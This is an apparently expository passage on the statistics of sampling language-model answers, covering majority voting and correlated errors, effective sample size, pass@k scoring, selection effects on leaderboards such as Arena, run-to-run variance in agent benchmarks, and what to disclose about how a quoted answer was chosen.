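With voting, benchmark accuracy levels off at the share of questions for which the most common answer is right, but *coverage*, the probability that at least one answer is correct, can keep rising. Iyengar found that voting over answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near 43% on competition maths problems while coverage reached 98%. Bay and Yearick found a similar gap with 256 answers per problem from a smaller Llama model. Voting raised accuracy from about 27% for a single answer to 45%, where it levelled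 off after about 64 answers, while coverage reached 88%. On about 43% of the problems, the model produced a right answer that lost the vote.

In the same data, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the problems that voting solved were ones the model usually got wrong. Voting could solve these because the model's mistakes were scattered across different answers.

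Voting can raise a model's average accuracy on a benchmark while lowering its chance of being right on most of the questions, so the statement in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples may hold only for the average. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models answer each of the 198 four-option science questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered the chance of being right on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

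Voting can lower accuracy on many questions and still raise the average, because many small losses can add up to less than a few large gains. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 10 percentage points. If it is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread across different answers, voting can raise its accuracy by up to 60 points. In Bahuguna's data, the largest gains were 66 and 70 points. The test was hard for these models, and voting would lower accuracy on far fewer questions for a model whose most common answer is usually right.

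### The effective number of samples

Forty answers from a model to the same question are much weaker evidence than forty independent witnesses, because the model may have a mistaken belief that affects every answer. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people from one household, and their correction also works for model answers.

Let *r* be the correlation between the correctness of two answers to the same question, measured across a set of questions. If *r* is 0, knowing that one answer is right says nothing about the other. If *r* is 1, the two are always right together or wrong together. The share of right answers among *n* answers to one question then has a variance $1+(n-1)r$ times as large as it would with independent answers. Dividing *n* by this factor gives the *effective number of samples*:

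$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 40 samples and a correlation of $r = 0.5$, the effective number of independent samples is 40/20.5, or about 1.95. Adding more samples cannot raise it above $1/r$, which is 2 here.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Bay and Yearick calculated values between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama-3 models on two sets of maths problems. The 10,000 answers in the data for each problem were about as useful for estimating a model's accuracy on the whole benchmark as one answer to each of two problems. In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that, for each of three small models, 32 answers were equivalent to between 1.7 and 2.1 independent answers.

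The draws don't influence one another. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions on the same problems and found almost no correlation (about 0.0007) after controlling for the problem. The overall correlation between answers arises because some problems are easier for the model than others. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on half of the questions and 15% of the time on the other half, and always makes the same mistake on any one question. The correlation is then about 0.5. A vote among 40 answers is right on nearly all of the first half and almost none of the second, so overall accuracy is about 50%, the same as with one answer.

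A vote among 40 can be better than a vote among two, even when the effective number has a fixed ceiling. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example in which all the voters copy one shared answer some of the time and otherwise answer independently. Each additional voter makes the majority more reliable on the occasions when they answer independently. The effective number measures how precisely a sample estimates an average, but the gain from voting depends on how often the most common answer is right.

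Yu and colleagues show that forecasts of voting accuracy can be badly wrong if they ignore the correlation between answers. They counted a vote as right if more than half of 32 answers were right. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 79% of single answers to school maths problems. If its answers had been independent, its votes would have been right essentially 100% of the time, but they were right 81.9% of the time. Mistral-7B was usually wrong, and the forecast assuming independence was 21%. The real figure was 42%, because some of the problems were easy for it. A forecast that allowed for differences in difficulty came within 1.5 points in each case.

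Correlation is also why retries solved far fewer of Iyengar's maths problems than independence predicts.

Most of the benefit of voting therefore comes early. Yu and colleagues used four trial answers per question to estimate the correlation, and from that chose how many answers to draw for the vote. The rule chose between four and ten, and accuracy was 96% to 103% of what 32 answers gave. (The figure above 100% is consistent with chance.)

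### Agreement as a sign of truth

The share of samples that agree can overstate how likely an answer is to be right. If 38 of 40 answers match, the answer is not necessarily about 95% likely to be right, though people often read agreement this way. GPT-5 mini answered each of the business hypotheses ten times, with an accuracy of about 80%. If its errors had been independent, the odds in favor of a unanimous verdict being right would have been about a million to one. In fact, only 84% of its unanimous verdicts were right, because it got some hypotheses wrong all ten times.

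Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether matching answers were correct on harder questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question, on GPQA Diamond and competition maths problems. In 77% of the GPQA results for the full GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the answers matched. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers matched less often but were slightly more accurate.

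Agreement was still somewhat informative. In every comparison, its rank correlation with whether the vote was right was between 0.20 and 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ordering. Part of the problem was that most participants asked for answers without the step-by-step reasoning that self-consistency normally uses. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%. A few of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key.

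Some of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content in only 35% of them. Both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. A system that repeats one prompt 50 times also repeats the order of the options, so a preference for a position looks like confidence in an answer.

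A small check with newer models found a similar pattern. Three Claude models each answered 48 questions ten times. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement across its answers, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. High agreement in one model is therefore not necessarily more trustworthy than moderate agreement in another.

Agreement among samples can fail completely as a sign of correctness when the questions are too hard for the model. In Bahuguna's experiment, the questions with the highest agreement had a correct winner 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and only 28.6% for Llama-3-8B, which did better on its low-agreement questions. Agreement is still a good sign that more samples won't change the winner, even when the winner is wrong. When Bahuguna used agreement among the first few samples to decide which questions needed a full vote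 of 64, accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of giving every question the full vote, with about a third fewer samples. Ding found that stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy.

The model's own probabilities don't necessarily fix this. Bahuguna measured the margin in probability between the option letter Qwen2.5-7B chose and the next most probable one. Across the whole benchmark, right answers were somewhat more likely than wrong ones to have a large margin, but there was no clear difference among answers to the same question. A weighted vote needs weights that favour the right answer over other answers to the same question, so a signal that only separates easy questions from hard ones doesn't help. Iwase and colleagues' results suggest that regenerating part of the reasoning can provide better weights, at least for reasoning models.

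Vo and colleagues tried to distinguish agreement that reflects knowledge from agreement that reflects habit. Their *B-score* for an answer is the share of fresh conversations in which the model gives that answer, minus the answer's share when the model is asked the same question repeatedly in one conversation and can see its earlier responses. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o favoured 7, which had a B-score of about 0.6 because the model stopped favouring it in the single conversation. On easy factual questions the score was close to zero, because the model kept giving the right answer. On hard questions, the share of GPT-4o's most common answer fell on average from 68% in fresh conversations to 39% in a single conversation, which suggests that much of the original agreement wasn't based on knowledge.

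The B-score helped much less when Vo and colleagues used it to decide which answers to accept on standard benchmarks. They tested several filters with and without a B-score check. Adding the check to a filter based on agreement across fresh conversations improved accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.8 points for the four models tested. The paper reports a larger average gain (2.9 points in one place and 4.8 in another), but most of it comes from improving a weak filter based on the model's stated confidence. Vo and colleagues also searched for the thresholds that gave the best accuracy, so gains on new questions could be smaller.

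### Asking different models

Using a panel of different models doesn't fully solve the problem, because even models trained by different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer and for more accurate models.

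The effective number formula estimates how many independent votes such panels are worth. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 votes. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 among five models, which makes them worth about 1.6 votes. The nine judges from seven model families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a correlation of about 0.39, according to Bay and Yearick, so they were worth about 2.2 votes.

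Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, from different companies, struggled with the same maths problems. Their success rates on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, and each solved the same 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two gained 1.6 points over the better single model, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures had been independent. Models that check answers also share mistakes, as Iyengar's judges did.

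A vote among several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them picked the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if each question had four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

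*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested every panel of three from a pool of 15 models. On a hard benchmark, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the panel's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Combining different models did help when they were about equally good. Voting on one answer from each of three such models beat voting on three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models, compared with 0.80 between repeated answers from one model.

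A vote cannot produce a right answer that none of the voters gave. Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition maths problems, and every model was wrong on 17 of them. In contrast, each multiple-choice science question was answered correctly by at least one model. But when Chen removed the options from 79 of those questions, every model failed on ten. When a panel appears to cover every question, some of its correct answers may therefore be lucky guesses.

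Agreement between two companies' models is better evidence than the same answer repeated by one model, if the two models' errors are less correlated than one model's errors across repeats. But it is still much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. In Ding's small comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them.

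### Showing only the winner

A system that shows only the winning answer hides how the votes were split. For yes-or-no answers from the 70/30 model, the table gives the likelihood ratio of each possible win for "yes" in a vote of five. The last column assumes that the model gives the same answer on every draw for half of the questions, with the same 70% and 30% rates.

| What the reader sees | All draws independent | Half of the questions have fixed answers |
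|---|---|---|
| "Yes" won 5 to 0 | 69 | 2.9 |
| "Yes" won 4 to 1 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| "Yes" won 3 to 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| "Yes" won | 5.1 | 3.3 |

If the draws are independent, a 5–0 win is about 30 times as strong as evidence as a 3–2 win, which is no stronger than a single "yes". A reader who sees only the winning answer has to treat both results the same way.

When the model always answers some questions the same way, as in this example, a 4–1 win is stronger evidence than a unanimous one. A split shows that the model's answer to this question can vary, so the four yeses are separate pieces of evidence, while five identical answers may be one fixed answer repeated. Real models are probably more accurate than this example assumes on questions they always answer the same way. Ding's positive correlations support this, and it would make a unanimous vote stronger evidence. But a reader still can't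 convert a split into a probability without knowing how often the model is consistently wrong.

The losing answers can also be useful. On many of the problems in Bay and Yearick's data, one of them was right. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rank the candidate answers by several features, including how often each appeared and how consistent the reasoning behind it was. The ranking model recovered right answers that a plain vote had missed. If 21 chains recommend one dose of a medicine and 19 recommend another, a person who sees only the winning dose doesn't know to look up both.

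Voting also makes a model's answers look more consistent than they are. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time, a majority vote among 25 answers returns "yes" 85% of the time, and a vote among 101 returns it 98% of the time.

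## Selection in benchmark scores and leaderboards

A company that tests a model on a benchmark must decide how many answers to draw per question and how to combine them into a score. Suppose the test has only true-or-false questions, the model has a 60% chance of getting each one right on any draw, and the company draws five independent answers per question. The company can then truthfully report any of four scores.

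| Score | What counts as a success | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A single answer is right | 60% | How often does someone who asks once get a right answer? |
| pass@5 (coverage) | At least one of five answers is right | 99% | How often could someone who can recognise a right answer find one among five? |
| All five, or pass^5 | Every answer is right | 8% | How often does the model succeed every time? |
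| Majority vote | At least three of five answers are right | 68% | How often is a product that takes a vote right? |

Two models with reported scores of 99% and 60% may be equally good. A programmer with a reliable test suite can use the 99%, although tests that accept wrong programs inflate it. A company that wants an agent to process invoices unsupervised should care more about the 8%.

The gaps are narrower on real benchmarks, where some questions are harder for the model than others. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with unit tests that check each fix. An agent using the model DeepSWE-preview fixed 34.4% of the bugs on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. If the bugs had been equally hard, it would have fixed 88%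 at least once and 0.5% all five times.

Drawing exactly *k* answers per question gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, so evaluators usually draw a larger number, *n*, and count the correct ones, *c*. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an unbiased estimate for each question, which evaluators then average over the benchmark:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

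The fraction is the share of possible sets of *k* answers, picked from the *n*, that contain no correct answer. If 3 of 10 answers are correct, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. Putting the observed 30% into the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ instead gives 83%. This shortcut gives an estimate that is too low on average, and the error shrinks as *n* grows, so a lab that used it could raise its score just by drawing more answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against treating the test cases that one program passes as if they were separate attempts.

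### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, xAI launched Grok 3 and compared it with rival models on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics exam with 30 questions. Data Phoenix (2025) reports that xAI's highest scores came from "cons@64", a vote among 64 answers to each question.

| Model | One attempt | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high effort) | 86.6% | not shown |

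An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing these voting scores with an o3-mini score that didn't use voting. On single attempts, o3-mini beat both Grok models. It would probably have gained from voting too, but the chart didn't show by how much. Grok 3 scored below Grok 3 mini on single attempts but above it with voting.

The objection was fair, but it doesn't show that o3-mini was the better model. On single attempts, o3-mini led Grok 3 mini by less than two questions. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode, without extra computing, beat o3-mini at high effort on three other tests.

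Some recent announcements report single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores separately. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, for example, gave one SRE-Bench score for a single attempt and another for success within four. Labels are often less specific. Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, lists entries such as "gpt-5.5-xhigh (codex-harness)" and "grok-4.20-multi-agent-beta-0309" in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). A reader can learn from these names how much effort the model was set to use, which scaffold ran it, or that several agents worked together, but not how many answers the system generated or how it chose among them.

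### 27 private models

A company can also choose among versions of a model before it publishes any score. The best-known evidence comes from Arena, called Chatbot Arena in early 2025. A user there types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). A statistical model turns these "battles" into scores. A model that leads another by 20 points should win about 53% of their battles, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64%.

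*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers, mostly between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model under codenames, saw all the scores, and published only the score of the version they released.

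Arena leaves private battles out of the data it publishes, so the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Models can misidentify their maker, so the counts are approximate. The researchers found 27 private models from Meta, all in March, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. The researchers found none from academic labs.

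Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they submitted models of their own. They entered the same version of Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling Arena. One entry scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other developers' models in between. They also entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The gap between the identical 8B entries is about what chance would produce. The 38-point gap between the 32B versions is about 2.2 times its standard error, so Arena's users probably did like one version more than the other.

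The researchers also simulated the practice, using versions whose true scores varied around an average of 1200. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more versions should increase the gain. In a second simulation, a company whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival by testing several and publishing the best, while the rival submitted only one.

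### Why the best of 27 scores about two standard errors too high

If all 27 of Meta's versions had been equally good, each measured score would still have differed from the true score by chance. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. A single score has a 2.3% chance of being at least two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of 27 independent scores is that high is $1-0.977^{27}$, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 is 2.0 standard errors above the true score.

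| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the highest score, in standard errors | Chance that its 95% interval contains the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8% |

When a model's battles are evenly matched, the standard error of its Arena score is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. The error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes, which agrees with the intervals for the Aya entries, and about 6 points after 3,000. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would therefore score about 22 points too high after 1,000 votes and about 13 after 3,000.

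Each version on Arena gets its own prompts and voters, so the errors are close to independent. On a fixed benchmark, all the versions answer the same questions, and questions that happen to suit one version probably suit the others too. A company that picks its highest-scoring version doesn't benefit from luck that all the versions share. If the scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the average excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.56 reduces it from 2.0 standard errors to 1.3.

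*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates that a reader judging whether a lead is real should treat 27 related versions like 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. Outsiders can't measure how alike the versions are, and even insiders can easily measure the wrong correlation. In one family of small Qwen models, the correlation was 0.90 across all the questions pooled but only 0.46 for the average of the two tests, because the smaller test contributed 91% of the random variation in that average.

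### The operators' reply

LMArena rejected the 100-point figure in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying it came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread and had nothing to do with real Arena scores. By LMArena's analysis, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each raises the score by about 11 points, and the gain disappears as new votes come in. LMArena also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one.

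LMArena and Singh and colleagues are partly measuring different things. By the arithmetic above, the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high after 3,000 votes, so LMArena's figure of 11 points is close to the effect of chance alone. The versions in Singh and colleagues' simulations also differed in quality, so their gain includes the benefit of finding a better model. That part of the gain is a real improvement, at least as judged by Arena's voters, but it is still unfair to a rival that didn't know it could test more than one version.

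LMArena denied favouring any provider. It said that all providers could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere in 2025. But it promised to state explicitly in a future policy that providers could test multiple versions, which suggests the earlier wording was easy to miss.

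A company allowed to publish only the higher score gains from random differences like the one between the identical Aya entries. The operators were right that those entries had overlapping confidence intervals, but this doesn't answer the complaint.

A few weeks earlier, LMArena had said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). People who downloaded Llama 4 Maverick got a different version.

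### What has changed at Arena

Since 18 September 2025, Arena has marked a score as "preliminary" if users voted on the model anonymously before its release. The mark stays until enough people have voted on the released model. LMArena originally planned to apply this rule only to companies that tested more than ten versions in parallel. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also requires a company that publishes a score shortly before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

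New votes reduce the effect of chance because nobody used them to choose the version. How fast they do so depends on how much weight Arena gives the old votes. If a score is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes and Arena weights old and new votes equally, the excess is still about 8 points after 2,000 new votes and about 1 point after 30,000. Counting only the new votes would remove the excess immediately, but the score would be noisier at first.

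Companies can still test several versions. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena shares the results privately with the company and then removes the anonymous model. The practice was already common under the old rules. LMArena's undated post *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

New votes also can't correct for a company tailoring its model to Arena's users. Private testing helps companies do this, because they receive prompts from the battles their models take part in. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. To measure the effect of training on this data, they trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of it they used. On ArenaHard, a set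 of 500 prompts from the site, the version without Arena data beat a Llama model 23.5% of the time, and the version with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. The objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve a lot on prompts like Arena's without improving on a broader test.

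### Leaderboards without private testing

Because of the winner's curse, the top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high even if every company submits one model and runs it once.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect by ranking models on many random subsets of a benchmark's tasks. They measured how far each subset's winner scored above its own result on the full benchmark, then scaled the difference down because the subsets were smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries, two models shared first place at 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 percentage points. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of those times by less than 0.9 points. The researchers concluded that the benchmark couldn't reliably separate the top 13 entries.

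Across 14 benchmarks, the first-place model's score was an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. To test the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and checked their scores on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the first-place score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to support the claim that the higher-ranked model was better, even before allowing for private testing. The top-ranked model's lead did pass an ordinary statistical test, but nobody outside the company that made it knows how many versions the company tried. The lead would have remained convincing if the company had tried somewhere between 13 and 17 versions with moderately similar scores, but not if it had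 tried 27.

### Choosing runs, seeds and scaffolds

Researchers who have only one model can still choose among runs. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, making 60,000 attempts in total. Depending on the setup, the best of ten runs with identical settings scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then "search for" in one run and "check" in the other. The first run ended in a broken patch and the second in a working one.

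The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Reporting the best of five runs of a new agent would therefore overstate its score by about 1.7 points on average. Papers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points, so comparing one group's best run with another group's only run can produce most of such an improvement even when the agents are equally good.

An honest comparison also needs more than one run of each agent. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs per agent is about

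$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. At 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs per agent and detecting 1 point takes 36. Many academic groups can't afford that.

The problem is worse on short exams. Each question on a 30-question AIME exam is worth 3.3 points, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) warns that a 3-point gain from one run is usually noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine reasoning models with 20 different seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random draws, and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The upper figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, since independent draws on 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points. Even with a standard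 deviation of 5 points, the best score from 20 seeds would be about 9 points too high on average.

Averaging scores over several seeds helps, but five may not be enough. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of five runs still has a standard error of 2.2 points. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) similarly reports that AIME 2025 results can differ noticeably between two sets of five runs.

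An agent's best run also doesn't show how reliable the agent is. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task, but the Qwen model couldn't reproduce that score consistently in its other runs.

The choice of scaffold can change a score far more than the choice of run. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with a simple scaffold the researchers had written, and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, a more elaborate one. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had used R2E-Gym in training, solved 31.4% with the simple scaffold and 34.4% with R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 therefore solved about twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview with the simple scaffold, but about the same number with R2E-Gym.

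There isn't always a neutral choice of scaffold, and a company can reasonably use the one that suits its model best, because customers can do the same. The comparison becomes misleading when one model gets weeks of tuning and its rivals get a default setup. Reiter (2025) describes how OpenAI reported a much higher SWE-bench Verified score for o1 than an outside researcher, Alejandro Cuadron, got when he ran the benchmark. Reiter thinks OpenAI's setup was perhaps defensible but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

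### What error bars fix

The usual standard error for a score of *p* on *N* tasks is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For Devstral-2's 63.5% on 500 tasks, it is 2.2 points. If the tasks are a fair sample of the work a reader cares about, this figure covers random variation both between runs and in which tasks the benchmark includes. Reporting such error bars would have prevented many claims about gaps of a point or two.

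Error bars on benchmark scores don't correct for selection. The bar around the best of 27 runs is as wide as the bar around any other run, but its centre is too high. Adding questions to the benchmark narrows the bar and reduces the excess in the same proportion, so with 27 independent, equally good candidates, the best run's 95% interval still misses the true score about half the time.

Ordinary error bars also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the evaluator's choice of prompt and judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge whether 141 chatbot answers were safe. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average safety score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 17%. Adding answers wouldn't reduce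 the uncertainty from strictness, so an evaluator who uses one judge and keeps adding them will get an ever narrower interval around a result that another judge might not support. In Messing's safety and political ideology tests, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that allowed for such choices.

The prompt mattered much less in Messing's test of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. But someone could still reverse the order of two models a point apart by choosing which wording to use for each. Messing estimates that, on Chatbot Arena data, averaging over several prompts and judges removes about 43% of the range available for gaming a score.

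A company that has picked its best version, run or prompt can get an unbiased score by testing the winner again and reporting only the new result. The new test has to replace every source of luck that influenced the choice. New votes are enough on Arena, and a new run is enough if the company chose among runs of one agent. If it chose among different models on the same 500 tasks, a rerun would keep any advantage the winner got from those particular tasks, so the company would need to test the winner on tasks it hadn't used to choose.

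## What to disclose about how an answer was chosen

A company that retests its best model on new tasks and reports only the new score has removed the effect of selection, so its readers don't need to correct for it. People who quote a chatbot or show off an agent's work rarely do this. Their readers can still judge roughly how much the answer shows about the model if they know how the person or program chose it.

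### What a reader needs to know

| Item to disclose | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, with earlier turns, files and any hidden instructions | Crediting the model with something the prompt supplied, or taking agreement with a leading question for a judgement |
| The model, version, date, settings and tools, and the product if there was one | Measuring the answer rate of a different system, or mistaking a product's hidden vote for a model's consistency |
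| The number of draws, including other wordings and other models | Treating one answer picked from many as a single draw |
| The selection rule | Correcting in the wrong way, or in the wrong direction |
| The stopping rule | Misreading the number of draws when some answers are missing |
| The spread of all the answers | Taking a rare answer for a typical one |

The most useful thing to disclose is usually the spread, meaning how many times the model gave each answer. Suppose a user of the 70/30 model shows a "yes" and truthfully says they picked it from five answers. The likelihood ratio is 1.20. If the user also says how many of the five were "yes", the ratio ranges from 0.08 for one "yes" to 69 for all five. A reader who has the full spread doesn't need to know why the user quoted a particular answer.

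The stopping rule matters most when the reader can't see the other answers. "I asked three times and got this yes" could mean that the user planned three draws and picked a "yes", which gives a ratio of 1.48. It could also mean that the user stopped at the first "yes", on the third try, which gives a ratio of only 0.43.

These items let readers correct only for selection. They don't show how often the model answers "yes" to false claims, which has to be measured on questions with known answers. The items also need to be specific. A note that "results may vary" probably does little, because participants in López-Pérez and colleagues' urn experiment corrected for missing draws only when they knew the exact rule.

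### Three model disclosures

The figures in these examples are invented. Someone quoting an answer could write:

> I asked Model X 2.1 "Do these two medicines interact?" on its public website on 3 December 2026, with web search and memory turned off. I asked ten times, each time in a new chat, and had chosen that number beforehand. Seven answers said yes, two said no and one said it depends on the dose. I quote the first answer that said yes. I tried no other wording and no other model. The appendix has all ten answers.

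On social media, a note like "yes in 7 of 10 new chats, same wording" would cover most of this. Someone who asked once can write "asked once, first answer".

A company showing a demonstration has to account for its choice of tasks as well:

> We tried 40 tasks and ran Model X 2.1 five times on each. It succeeded in 10 of the 200 runs, and at least once on 9 of the tasks. The video shows one success from each of those 9. We cut only the waiting time. The full prompts, the list of all 40 tasks and three typical failures are on the page linked below.

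For an agent's result, the reader needs to know about the checker:

> The agent was allowed up to ten attempts. It wrote six fixes and returned the first one that passed the project's 212 tests, which it could read but not change. When our engineers reviewed past fixes that had passed, 6% of those from first attempts were wrong, compared with 19% of those from fifth or later attempts.

Many developers won't have the figures in the last sentence, but they can still give the number of attempts. A reader can then tell whether the answer is one of the late acceptances that deserve a closer look.

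### Why disclosure may not come unprompted

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that people with evidence will disclose it even if no rule requires them to. The argument assumes that they can prove what their evidence is and that everyone knows they have it. Readers then infer that anyone who stays silent has unfavorable evidence, so nearly everyone has a reason to disclose.

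Suppose every user of the 70/30 model asks up to five times, stopping at the first "yes", and has a complete log that readers would believe. The table shows how much evidence each user's "yes" provides with and without the log.

| Try that gave the first "yes" | Likelihood ratio if the user shows the log | Likelihood ratio without a log, if everyone with a better log shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 1.20 |
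| 2 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

At first, readers give every undocumented "yes" the average ratio of 1.20. Users who succeeded on the first try can get a higher ratio by showing their logs, so they do. The average for everyone else then drops to 0.56, which gives users who succeeded on the second try a reason to show theirs. This continues until only users who needed all five tries keep their logs private, so readers can infer that an undocumented "yes" took five tries. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

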